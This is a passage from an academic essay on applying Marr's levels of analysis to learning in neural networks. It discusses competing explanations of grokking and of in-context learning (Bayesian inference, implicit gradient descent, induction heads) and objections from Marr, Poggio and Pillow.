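| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer | AdamW, a variant of gradient descent, on 30% of pairs | Strong weight decay |
| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, squaring units | Lowest loss on all pairs | Shrinks towards zero |
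| Kumar and colleagues | One hidden layer | Plain gradient descent on 90% of pairs | None |
| Rubin and colleagues | One hidden layer, squaring units | Langevin dynamics until the distribution settles | Weight decay, plus noise |

Nanda and colleagues explain how a trained network gets its answers, and Morwani and colleagues explain why it would use waves. Their claims are compatible, except about the number of frequencies.

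Explanations of grokking conflict over the role of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok without any regularization. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that a network has one circuit that memorizes and another that generalizes. The generalizing circuit is learned more slowly but produces equally strong scores with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favors it. Kumar and colleagues gave a counterexample, a network with p = 23 that grokked with no weight decay even though the overall size of its weights grew during training.

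The counterexample refutes the claim that grokking always requires weight decay or shrinking weights. It doesn't show that Nanda's transformer could have grokked without them, because the network, loss and optimizer were all different. Kumar and colleagues suggested that weight decay may help by forcing a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes a fast lazy phase followed by a slow drift towards a better solution, in which weight decay triggers or speeds up the move between them. Without weight decay, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between the size of the weights and delayed generalization as unclear.

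Marr's scheme can't help here, because both sides are making claims about how training works.

### Can a posterior explain a delay?

In Nanda's experiment, the network fails on new pairs at step 5,000 and gets nearly all of them right at step 15,000. The posterior is the same at both steps, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

Rubin and colleagues don't claim that it does. The transition they describe happens as the amount of data, the noise or the network's width changes, and they note that researchers have also seen grokking as sample size varies. In this sense the two accounts explain different things: how much data a network needs before useful features become probable, and how long training takes to find them.

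A Bayesian theorist might go further and say that the network is slow because it has to get from one state to the other. In a first-order transition, a barrier of improbable weights can separate the two states, so the network can stay in the first for a while, just as pure vapor can stay a gas below its boiling point. This could well cause a delay, but the length of the delay would depend on the noise and the step size, so the explanation would be about dynamics. It also fits Nanda's run poorly, because gradient descent on the whole training set adds no noise to carry the weights over a barrier, and the five frequencies grew steadily for thousands of steps before the jump.

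Many experiments on grokking can't separate the two accounts, because they change the posterior and the dynamics together. Weight decay acts as a prior, and multiplying the output by α changes which functions random weights produce. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) also changes both. It restricts a network's architecture so that the network can't memorize without waves, and reports that this speeds up grokking. A cleaner test would change only the learning rate, which doesn't affect the posterior.

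*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) connects the amount of data with the delay on a different task. Networks must recover a hidden direction from data that reveal the size of each input's component along it but not the sign. The theory predicts that gradient descent learns the direction only with more than about six examples per input dimension. In an experiment with 5,000 dimensions, the network learned nothing useful with five examples per dimension. With 15 it grokked after about 100 steps, and with 50 it learned quickly, with almost no gap between its performance on old and new examples. The delay grows as the amount of data falls towards the threshold. If modular addition behaves the same way, a theorist who knew only the threshold could predict which datasets would cause long delays, but would need a theory of training to predict how long the delays would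 be.

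## In-context learning explained at three levels

Language models can pick up a task from a prompt after their training has ended, an ability researchers call in-context learning. For example, when GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was given the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it assigned the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities, and the network's weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt.

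In grokking, the learner is the training procedure, whereas during in-context learning the trained network is itself a learner. It takes the examples in a prompt as its data and returns a prediction. Marr's three questions can therefore all be asked about one system, and the second premise of the argument for compatibility holds.

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. Some test how well a network does a task after being given a few examples of it. Others measure how much better a network predicts the later tokens (words or parts of words) of a long text than the earlier ones. An explanation of one result may not explain the other.

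### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a computational-level account. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept, which determines what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, a name often comes before a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to work out the concept from the text so far. Its prediction for a prompt is then

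p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts.

Suppose there are only two kinds of document. In 20% of them "was" comes before a nationality, and in the other 80% it comes before an occupation. Each example in the prompt is ten times as probable in the first kind as in the second. One example then raises the probability of the first kind from 20% to 71%, and two raise it to 96%. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 in the first kind and 0.01 in the second, its overall probability rises from 0.19 with no examples to 0.65 with one and 0.87 with two.

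Real prompts are odder than this, because they make jumps, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that a biography of Einstein seldom would. These jumps between examples are improbable under any concept and can mislead the learner. Xie and colleagues studied documents produced by hidden Markov models, which move randomly between unseen states and emit a token at each one. They proved that the most probable answer becomes the right one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more evidence about the concept than the jumps can cancel. Longer examples carry more of this evidence.

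The proof describes an ideal predictor that has learned the distribution of its training documents exactly. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training documents had only one concept. The transformer they tested on prompts from five new concepts failed, as a learner that chooses among the concepts it already knows should.

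The ideal predictor doesn't fully explain some of the results. An LSTM and a 12-layer transformer predicted the documents about equally well, with losses of 1.35 and 1.33, but the LSTM got 96% of the prompts right and the transformer 81%. Both learned from the same documents, so they had the same ideal prediction, and the difference must come from how each network approximates it.

### Gradient descent inside the network

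One candidate algorithm is gradient descent, which the attention layers would carry out on the examples in the prompt. Unlike the gradient descent that trained the network, it would change activations instead of weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how a single attention layer can do this.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the input 3. A linear model that predicts w times the input should learn w = 2 and answer 6. If w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.3, and the loss is half the squared error averaged over the two examples, one step of gradient descent moves w to 1.5, so the model answers 4.5.

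An attention layer can get the same answer without ever storing w:

1. Multiply the new input by each earlier input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. In a transformer these products determine how much attention each example receives.
2. Multiply each product by that example's output, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.
3. Add the results and multiply by 0.15, the learning rate divided by the number of examples. The answer is 4.5.

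The layer also replaces the outputs 2 and 4 with the remaining errors, 0.5 and 1. A second layer repeats the procedure on these errors and adds 1.125 to the answer, which becomes 5.625. A second step of gradient descent gives the same number.

A network that can implement gradient descent might still learn a different procedure. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer network on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples each, using a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax normalization. Its predictions closely matched one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside the training range. The trained weights also matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling. This is unusually direct evidence about the algorithm, whereas matching predictions alone would be weaker evidence because two different procedures can give the same predictions.

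The evidence is weaker for deeper networks, which did better than plain gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step matched them well, but the experimenters had to tune ten extra parameters to match a five-layer network, and the simple comparison of weights no longer worked. The match was also worse with standard attention. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, and expect gradient descent to be only one of several mechanisms.

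### Heads that copy

Each attention layer contains several heads, which look for different things in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of in-context learning to pairs of heads that work together. One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which the name "Dursleys" keeps recurring. The tokens include "D", "urs" and "leys". When the network has just read "urs" for a second time, it predicts the next token in two steps:

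1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it. The earlier "leys" therefore carries a mark that "urs" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for a position with that mark. It finds the earlier "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences the network has never seen, but it can also lead to errors. After two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", networks with induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

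Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In networks with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads appeared in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means the network assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. One-layer networks developed neither the heads nor the improvement.

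The formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could coincide because they share a cause. Perhaps the networks had only just learned to combine layers, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. To test this, the experimenters altered the architecture so that a head could look directly at the token before each position, which let one layer do what normally takes two. One-layer networks then learned in context, and deeper ones learned to do so earlier. In small attention-only networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The experimenters did not remove heads from the largest models, so the evidence for those models is mainly a correlation.

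Ku and colleagues list induction heads under implementation, but the altered one-layer networks suggest that the finding spans two levels. "Find the last occurrence of this token and copy what followed" is a procedure, so it belongs at the algorithmic level. An ordinary network needs heads in two layers to carry out this procedure, while the altered network needs only one layer. This difference in wiring belongs at the implementation level.

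*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Bansal and colleagues removed heads from a model in order, starting with those that copied least. The model's total capacity to copy fell almost steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all the heads contribute to copying.

### When a network memorizes its tasks

A learner that chooses among known concepts should fail on new ones, but some transformers do well on tasks that were not in their training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both results with two Bayesian predictors that have different priors. In one of the paper's three settings, each task is an urn with its own mixture of colored balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn.

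Suppose the training data came from only two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%. A memorizing predictor assigns probability only to these two. After two red balls and one blue, it gives the first urn a probability of 72% and predicts red with a probability of 0.70. A generalizing predictor starts by treating every mixture as equally likely, and after the same three balls it predicts red with a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60. The difference matters most for a new urn that is half red. After 50 red balls and 50 blue, the generalizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.50, while the memorizing predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the second urn and gives red a probability of 0.20.

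The memorizing predictor does better on the training tasks, but it has to store all of them. Wurgaft and colleagues write the logarithm of the odds in its favor as

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔK^β is the penalty for its extra complexity, which is estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ depend on the network and the task. The trained network's prediction is an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds.

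Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalizes. Later the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss outweighs the penalty, and the network memorizes. If α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and the penalty is 10, the network switches at step 10,000. If adding tasks doubles the penalty to 20, it switches at step 40,000. The delay should therefore grow faster than the penalty, and it should grow further because adding tasks also shrinks the memorizing predictor's advantage.

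Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some of the saved networks from 11 training runs and predicted the outputs of the rest. Across 72 combinations of settings, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in linear regression. Its agreement with the networks averaged 0.92 in a classification task, and its rank correlation with them was 0.97 for the urns. It also correctly predicted that the time until memorization would grow faster than the number of tasks.

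This is impressive for a theory that doesn't use the weights, but the formula is partly a theory of dynamics. For an ideal Bayesian learner, evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, which would make α zero. Wurgaft and colleagues base the slower growth in their formula on how loss usually falls during training. Wider networks also needed a smaller β, so part of the "prior" was fitted to the networks whose behavior it explains. Lowering the learning rate over time also made the networks follow the formula more closely, although this changes neither the tasks nor the complexity of the predictors.

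The fit also covers only tasks like those in training, in settings where two predictors are enough. Still, Wurgaft and colleagues resolve a dispute over whether a network that generalizes is Bayesian. Other researchers had called such a network "non-Bayesian" because memorizing is optimal for the training tasks. But generalizing is also optimal for a learner that starts with a strong enough preference for simplicity, so the answer depends on which prior the theorist attributes to the network.

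### A test for any prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a test that does not depend on the prior. They considered data whose order carries no information, such as the results from separate patients in a drug trial. For such data, a Bayesian learner has the martingale property, which means that imagining further results doesn't change its predictions on average.

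Suppose a learner starts by treating every recovery rate as equally likely, then sees 6 of 8 patients recover. It gives the next patient a 0.70 chance of recovery. If it first imagines one more patient, its estimate rises to 0.727 after an imagined recovery and falls to 0.636 after an imagined failure. It imagines a recovery 70% of the time, so its average estimate is still 0.7 × 0.727 + 0.3 × 0.636 = 0.70. If its estimates moved to 0.80 and 0.60 instead, they would average 0.74, and the learner would have become more optimistic without any new data.

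Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments with artificial data. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's should. Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

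The drift falsifies a narrower claim, that these models correctly apply Bayes' rule to data they treat as unordered. A Bayesian learner has the martingale property only if it assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, and in most text order does matter. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so even the ideal predictor could fail the test. The narrower result matters to anyone who wants to use one of these models to fill in data for missing patients.

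A second kind of incoherence, unrelated to order, appeared in an experiment that Ku and colleagues describe, in which GPT-4 judged the probabilities of related events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but sums of this kind were systematically wrong. However, GPT-4 gave these answers in words, and they may differ from the probabilities that the network assigns to tokens.

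### Beliefs in the activations

If a network infers a hidden cause, its activations might contain the posterior. A belief state is an ideal predictor's current distribution over hidden states. After two red balls and one blue, the memorizing predictor's belief state is 72% for the first urn and 28% for the second. With two urns, each belief state is a point on a line, and with three, a point in a triangle. In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and reported that a linear map could recover the belief states from the networks' activations.

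This result extends the Bayesian account to the algorithmic level, since it concerns what the network represents while computing an answer. But the standard that Haefner and colleagues set for the brain requires more than a map from activations to probabilities. Later computations must also follow the rules of probability under that map. An experimenter could test this in a transformer by moving the activations from one belief state to another and checking whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

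Researchers have begun to combine the two kinds of evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses one Bayesian model, with a posterior over concepts, to explain both in-context learning and activation steering. In activation steering, an experimenter changes a language model's behavior by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. The Bayesian model is easier to refute because it predicts the effects of these interventions as well as the effects of prompts.

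### Errors predicted from the training objective

McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict a language model's mistakes, and found that GPT-4 counted 30 letters far more reliably than 29. The prior is how common an answer is in writing, and the question supplies the likelihood. Suppose a list has 29 letters and the likelihood favors 29 over 30 by two to one, but 30 is five times as common in writing. The model would then favor 30 by five to two and miscount. If the list had 30 letters, the prior would favor the correct answer.

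The same reasoning applies to codes. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

The training objective implies these errors only with the further assumption that the network counts imperfectly, which lets the prior influence its answer. For a predictor that can count, a list of 29 letters rules out the answer 30, however common that number is. An explanation of how often GPT-4 miscounts would have to describe its counting procedure.

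McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI had optimized for reasoning. It did much better than GPT-4, a 2023 model, on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable. The improvement is compatible with their approach, because training a model to reason well adds a goal beyond predicting text. It also means that the GPT-4 figures are not a reliable guide to how well a 2026 model can count.

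### How far the three accounts fit together

The accounts at the three levels fit together best in linear regression. If each problem's weights are drawn from a bell curve centered on zero and the data have no noise, gradient descent from zero approaches the posterior mean, as it did in the two-weight model. When von Oswald and colleagues put the inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network first learned to copy neighboring tokens together and then matched one step of gradient descent. In such a network, the posterior mean is the ideal answer, gradient descent moves towards it, and copying makes gradient descent possible.

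Even so, a single step of gradient descent leaves some error where an ideal learner would make none, because ten noise-free examples determine ten unknown weights exactly. The one-layer network therefore does not compute the posterior mean, although a network with more layers can get closer to it.

The prompt about nationalities is harder to explain at all three levels. A literal induction head would promote "German" and "Indian" because they followed "was" earlier, but "Polish" appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads in large models match and complete patterns loosely. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that gradient descent can work on learned representations instead of raw inputs. Either mechanism could explain how a large model infers that the task is to name nationalities, but the direct evidence for both comes from much smaller networks.

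Some observations refute one account but not another. The gradient step sums contributions from all the examples, so their order doesn't affect it. When Xie and colleagues reordered the same four examples, their four-layer transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points, so it can't have relied only on the gradient procedure. The Bayesian account allows some effect of order, but an effect this large probably means that the network approximated the Bayesian ideal poorly. The four-layer transformer also predicted the training documents less well than the larger transformers did.

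Removing induction heads tests a different claim, that copying is the main mechanism. If a large model could still name Curie's nationality without them, that claim would be false, but the model might still be inferring a concept. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 language models and found that performance after a few examples depended mainly, especially in the larger models, on other heads that encode the task as a whole. This counts against induction heads as the main explanation of how large models learn tasks from examples. It fits the Bayesian account better, because a network that infers a concept has to represent it somewhere.

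## Objections to applying Marr's levels to systems that learn

Modular addition and linear regression are unusual tasks for a neural network because anyone can specify the correct output for every input before training begins. Engineers mostly train networks on tasks for which nobody can state the function. For those tasks, there may be nothing informative to put at Marr's computational level. Marr himself worried about such cases long before deep learning.

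### Problems without a simple theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the solutions to information-processing problems into two types. A Type 1 theory explains what has to be computed, and why, separately from any algorithm. The Fourier transform has one. Marr considered such a theory a permanent result, since later researchers may find faster algorithms but never have to work out the theory again. Other problems have only a Type 2 theory, and are solved by many processes acting at once, whose "interaction is its own simplest description".

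Marr's example of a likely Type 2 problem was predicting how a protein folds. A protein is a long chain of amino acids, and many forces act on it as it folds into its final shape. Only a few of these forces are decisive at any moment, and which ones are decisive keeps changing. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it fails if most forces are crucial at some stage. The most promising researchers of the 1970s therefore simulated the process in detail and waited for the chain to settle. Marr added that there is a spectrum between the two types.

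Marr had already given up an elegant theory in his own field. Bela Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in simple statistics, such as how often each brightness occurs or how often two brightnesses occur a certain distance apart. Julesz then found textures that look the same even though they differ in the second of these statistics. This was consistent with his proposal, which said only that a difference was necessary, but it left open which differences people can see. Marr replaced the theory with a collection of processes that group edges and lines, with untidy details and an apparently arbitrary preference for vertical and horizontal arrangements. He warned that the true explanation of texture vision might be a very different kind of theory from Julesz's, even if Julesz's usually predicted people's judgments correctly.

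The same could be true of the dog and cat classifier. "It answers 'dog' when it sees grass" is a short rule that predicts most of the network's labels. But the network might add up thousands of small cues about color, texture and lighting that usually but not always agree with the rule. The rule would then be an approximation like Julesz's, and the only complete theory of the classifier would be the full set of cues.

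Lillicrap and Kording give some reason to expect this for large networks. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the compressed versions either. Lillicrap and Kording also cite an estimate that people recognize roughly 30,000 categories of objects and probably know a lot about each.

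The best reply comes from Marr's own paper, where he called it the main difficulty of AI research that nobody can be sure whether a problem has a Type 1 theory, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A large, clumsy program may work because of a simple principle that its programmer never noticed. Nobody had noticed the principle behind networks that do modular addition until Nanda and colleagues found the circles inside them. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's internal complexity typically falls when it groks, as if it had replaced a long list of memorized examples with something shorter. Training can therefore move a network from the Type 2 end of Marr's spectrum towards the Type 1 end. However, recognizing dogs may not have a simple theory like the one for addition.

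This objection limits the compatibility thesis but doesn't refute it. If a classifier has only a Type 2 theory, its features and circuits fully explain how it labels photographs, and its computational level contains little more than a record of inputs and outputs. The objection doesn't affect the Bayesian account, because that account usually describes the learning process. A theorist can hope to explain the learning process informatively at all three levels, but perhaps not the network it produces.

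### Objective, intended function and learned function

The question of what a trained network computes is harder than it looks, because three different things could be the answer:

- The training objective takes the weights and the training photographs and returns the loss.
- The intended function takes a photograph and returns the label that the team wants.
- The learned function takes a photograph and returns the label that the network gives.

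In modular addition, the intended and learned functions agree on every input once a network has grokked completely, and no other function gets a perfect score on the full set of pairs. This is one reason theorists' accounts of that task fit together so well. In the dog and cat classifier, the two functions give different outputs for a photograph of a cat on a lawn. The objective does not score that photograph, because it covers only the photographs in the training set.

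The objective is usually taken as the computational-level description, but it is incomplete by itself. Marr remarked that "take the opponent's king" states the goal of chess without adequately characterizing the computational problem of playing it. "Make the loss small" is inadequate in the same way. A computational theory of the learning process must also specify which of the many functions with a small loss the learner should choose, and explain why that choice will work for new photographs. A posterior whose prior favors simple functions does both, provided the data are simple in the way the prior assumes. In this respect, the Bayesian account is a better computational theory than the objective.

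The objective is even less suitable as a description of the trained network. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that the deep Q-network, a program that plays Atari games, doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. They point out that its goal never included knowledge of objects, but the trained network might have acquired some anyway.

The intended function has a clear purpose, since users want an app that recognizes dogs. It is also the standard by which some of the network's answers count as errors. But it doesn't describe what the network computes, which is a different function. No one can write the intended function down as a rule about pixels either, which is why the team trained a network.

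*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* requires a computational-level description to specify at least the input–output function. Every trained network meets this minimum, because its weights specify the function it has learned. But Marr wanted more than the kind of specification that weights or a working program provide. He complained in *Vision* that AI researchers had treated working programs as theories, and that they often had no way to know whether a program would handle a particular case except by running it.

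Marr also wanted a computational-level theory to give a reason for the function. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) interprets this "why" part as explaining why the function is appropriate for the task. The grass rule was appropriate for the training photographs but not for a cat on a lawn. So the learned function is the right candidate for the trained network's computational level, but explaining why the network computes it requires looking at the learning process and its data.

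Researchers may not have to guess a network's function in advance. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, propose to infer it from the network's activity. They assume that each neuron's responses are optimized to drive the network towards certain desirable states, and then infer which states those are. They call the result a reward function, and they can use it to predict how the network's activity should change if its surroundings or connections change. Because the method assumes a goal, it may report one even for a network that has no simple goal. Researchers can check the inferred goal by testing its predictions. If the network adapts to a new environment as predicted, the goal describes more than the recordings used to infer it.

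### Learning and evolution as levels

Marr explained his levels using a cash register, whose design is fixed, but a neural network changes as it learns. A critic might object that the levels apply only to a network that has finished training.

For ordinary training, the reply is that a procedure can take time and still compute a function, as adding numbers by carrying digits does. Systems that never stop learning are harder to fit into Marr's levels. Suppose an app updates its classifier whenever a user corrects it, so that it labels a photograph of a cat "dog" on Monday and "cat" on Friday. No function from photographs to labels describes this app, because the same photograph gets two labels, but a function of the photograph and all the corrections so far does. We can ask Marr's three questions about that function. In-context learning works the same way, with the earlier part of the prompt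 in place of the corrections.

Poggio thought that the scheme itself needed to change, and called the absence of learning from Marr's *Vision* a surprising omission. His revised list has five levels:

1. evolution
2. learning and development
3. computation
4. algorithms
5. wetware, hardware, circuits and components

He suggested that a description of a learning algorithm and its prior assumptions might be deeper and more useful than a description of what the system has learned. He applied the same reasoning to evolution, arguing that someone who knew how to evolve learning machines could build one without understanding its learning algorithm. He also doubted that good learning algorithms alone could explain how people learn so much from so few examples, and thought that evolution must have supplied a great deal of prior knowledge.

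Poggio's own theory of object recognition suggests a different place for learning in Marr's levels. He estimated that changes in position, angle and distance give a single object at least 10⁸ distinguishable images, whereas people can distinguish perhaps 100 to 1,000 types of dog. Most of the variation a learner faces therefore comes from viewpoint rather than from differences between dogs. If the visual system first learns a representation that stays the same across viewpoints, it could need only one labelled example instead of about 10⁸. He concluded that the main task of the relevant part of the visual system is to learn how images transform and then discount those transformations.

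This argument concerns what a learner should learn and why, and it doesn't depend on any particular procedure, so it is a computational-level theory of learning. Learning thus has its own computational level, as Nishihara suggested in his comment on Poggio's list, rather than being a level above computation. Joel Leibo made a related point about the top of the list when he asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm. If it is, evolution and learning are different answers to an algorithmic question. They are also different processes, since evolution produces learners and learners produce skills. Marr's three questions therefore apply to each process.

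The same arrangement works for artificial networks. Engineers try out architectures and keep the ones that train well, training produces weights, and the trained network labels photographs. The Bayesian account takes a network's prior as given, and the engineers' search helps explain where that prior comes from. This arrangement requires a separate set of levels for each process, but it doesn't put the Bayesian, dynamics and representation accounts in conflict.

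### Explaining a network by its recipe

Some researchers go further and argue that, because learning is so important, theorists should explain networks by how they came about and give up on a compact account of what the weights do. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) laid the groundwork for this view in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* by hypothesizing that the brain optimizes cost functions, as machine learning programs do, and that these functions differ between brain regions and change during development. Richards and colleagues (2019) argued in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* that a deep network is best understood through its objective function, learning rule and architecture instead of unit by unit, and they recommended the same approach for the brain.

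Lillicrap and Kording defended this preference on practical grounds. A set of working weights is useful for little beyond the task the network already does. Someone who knows the objective, learning rule and architecture can change the network, apply the method to a new problem and predict the effects of some changes. They also rejected a popular analogy between brains and gases. Physicists can replace the positions of countless atoms with temperature and pressure because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each nerve cell may differ from the others, and its memory may in effect go back to the animal's birth. A short summary of a brain's activity is therefore unlikely to be able to do what the brain does.

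The three-part recipe leaves out the training data, even though a second team that followed the same recipe with photographs of dogs and cats in all kinds of places might get a network that uses ears. *Beyond the reducing valve* gives a newer description of the scheme that adds training data as a fourth part. Even then, the only general way to find out which rule the recipe produces is to follow it, which is much like the situation Marr complained about.

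It is also hard to infer which architecture and objective produced a given network or brain. *Beyond the reducing valve* reports a large comparison in which models with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. A match between one trained network and brain recordings is therefore only weak evidence that the brain has the same objective.

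The recipe fits into Marr's scheme fairly easily when it is understood as a description of the learning process. The objective helps to specify the goal of learning, and the learning rule is part of the algorithm. The architecture also helps to specify the learning problem, because it defines which functions the learner can choose from, though it later becomes part of the trained network's procedure. A theorist can consistently accept both this description and a circuit diagram of the trained network. The disagreement is over whether anyone will find circuit diagrams that people can understand, and therefore over which explanations are worth looking for. Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility of finding such diagrams, and interpretability researchers have since found them for some small networks.

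### Do the levels sort theories at all?

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow made a more sweeping criticism in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024). He had explained his own research in Marr's terms for years before he changed his mind. The paper was one side of a debate in *The Journal of Physiology*, and Máté Lengyel argued the other.

Pillow first accused Marr of favoring the computational level. He accepted that starting from the problem works for easy cases. In 1948, for example, Lloyd Jeffress worked out how an animal could locate a sound from the difference in when it reaches each ear. His algorithm used delay lines, which hold back the earlier signal until the later one arrives, and experimenters found evidence for such circuits only decades later. Pillow argued that the approach has failed on hard problems such as object recognition. Engineers abandoned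 the intermediate representations in Marr's own theory of vision, and programs that learn from large datasets overtook it. Researchers who simply recorded from the brain discovered things that no computational theory had predicted, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves.

This is a good argument against always starting at the computational level, but it concerns the order of research. Nanda and colleagues found how a transformer adds by examining its activations, and Morwani and colleagues later derived a similar solution from a principle. Whether their claims agree doesn't depend on which group went first.

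Pillow's second criticism is that the levels can't be separated in brains and neural networks as they can in digital computers. His third bears more directly on the compatibility thesis, because in it he denies that the levels sort research into useful groups. He pointed to recurrent neural networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, so their response to an input depends on what came before. Neuroscientists often train these networks on tasks that animals do and compare the results with brain recordings. Some researchers put this work at the computational level. Pillow thought Marr would have disagreed, since a trained network is a working program without a theory, but Pillow himself saw a plausible case for any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the problem. He also noted that rival lists of levels keep appearing. He counted seven levels in Poggio's revision,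 which has five lines, and cited an argument that analog computers need only two, because their algorithm and implementation are the same.

Suppose a recurrent network learns to judge whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right, a common task in experiments with monkeys. A researcher might use it to argue for a claim at any of Marr's three levels: that the monkeys' choices are close to the best possible (computational), that they decide by adding up evidence over time (algorithmic), or that a certain pattern of connections between nerve cells does the adding (implementation). The network is a tool for supporting all of these claims, so it does not itself belong to a level.

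Defenders of the levels can therefore answer that Marr's scheme is suited to sorting claims, not methods or models. Bechtel and Shagrir defend it in similar terms, as three types of analysis that each contribute something the others don't. According to Mueller and Palmer in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, Lengyel's companion article argues for a pluralistic approach that builds on Marr's original insight and extends it to present-day computational neuroscience. Hamrick and Mohamed's treatment of the Atari program shows how sorting claims can help. Marcus's complaint about the program could mean that it had the wrong goal, or that its convolutional network was a poor way to represent objects. These claims need different replies, and two people could argue for a long time before noticing that they were discussing different ones.

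Pillow prefers to divide models into descriptive ones, which capture the statistical structure of a dataset, and normative ones, which start from what would be optimal. This division separates the normative reading of the posterior from the as-if reading more directly than Marr's levels do. But Marr's algorithmic level can include both a circuit diagram and the central flow, which Cohen and colleagues derived from the rule that updates the weights, and Pillow's division has no obvious place for either.

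Pillow's third criticism defeats the compatibility thesis in its general form, although the levels remain useful for sorting claims. The first premise assigns each of the three accounts to a single level, but each account is a body of work, like research with recurrent networks, and contains claims at more than one level. For instance, the normative reading of the posterior is a computational-level claim, while the sampling reading is an algorithmic-level claim that competes directly with other theories of training. Revising the list of levels would not prevent this.

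The thesis that survives these objections is about particular claims, and it has to be defended separately for each pair. The levels can help a theorist see whether two claims answer the same question, but if they do, the levels can't settle which claim is right. In *Levels of biological plausibility*, Love gives similar advice to neuroscientists, who sometimes defend a model by saying that it operates at the level of real biology. He thinks they should instead compare models by the usual methods of model selection. For theories of training, that means comparing what each predicts about networks that researchers have trained. For example, Mingard's Gaussian process failed to predict how small convolutional networks would label certain photographs, and assigning it to a different level wouldn't change that.

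## Constraints that one level puts on another

A true answer at one of Marr's levels rules out many answers at another, even if the levels are loosely coupled, as the third premise of the argument for compatibility holds. A cross-level constraint is a fact at one level that rules out some claims at another or makes them less likely. Two theories at different levels can both be true only if they satisfy every such constraint, so the premise gives little reason to think they are compatible until someone has listed and tested the constraints.

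### Where constraints come from

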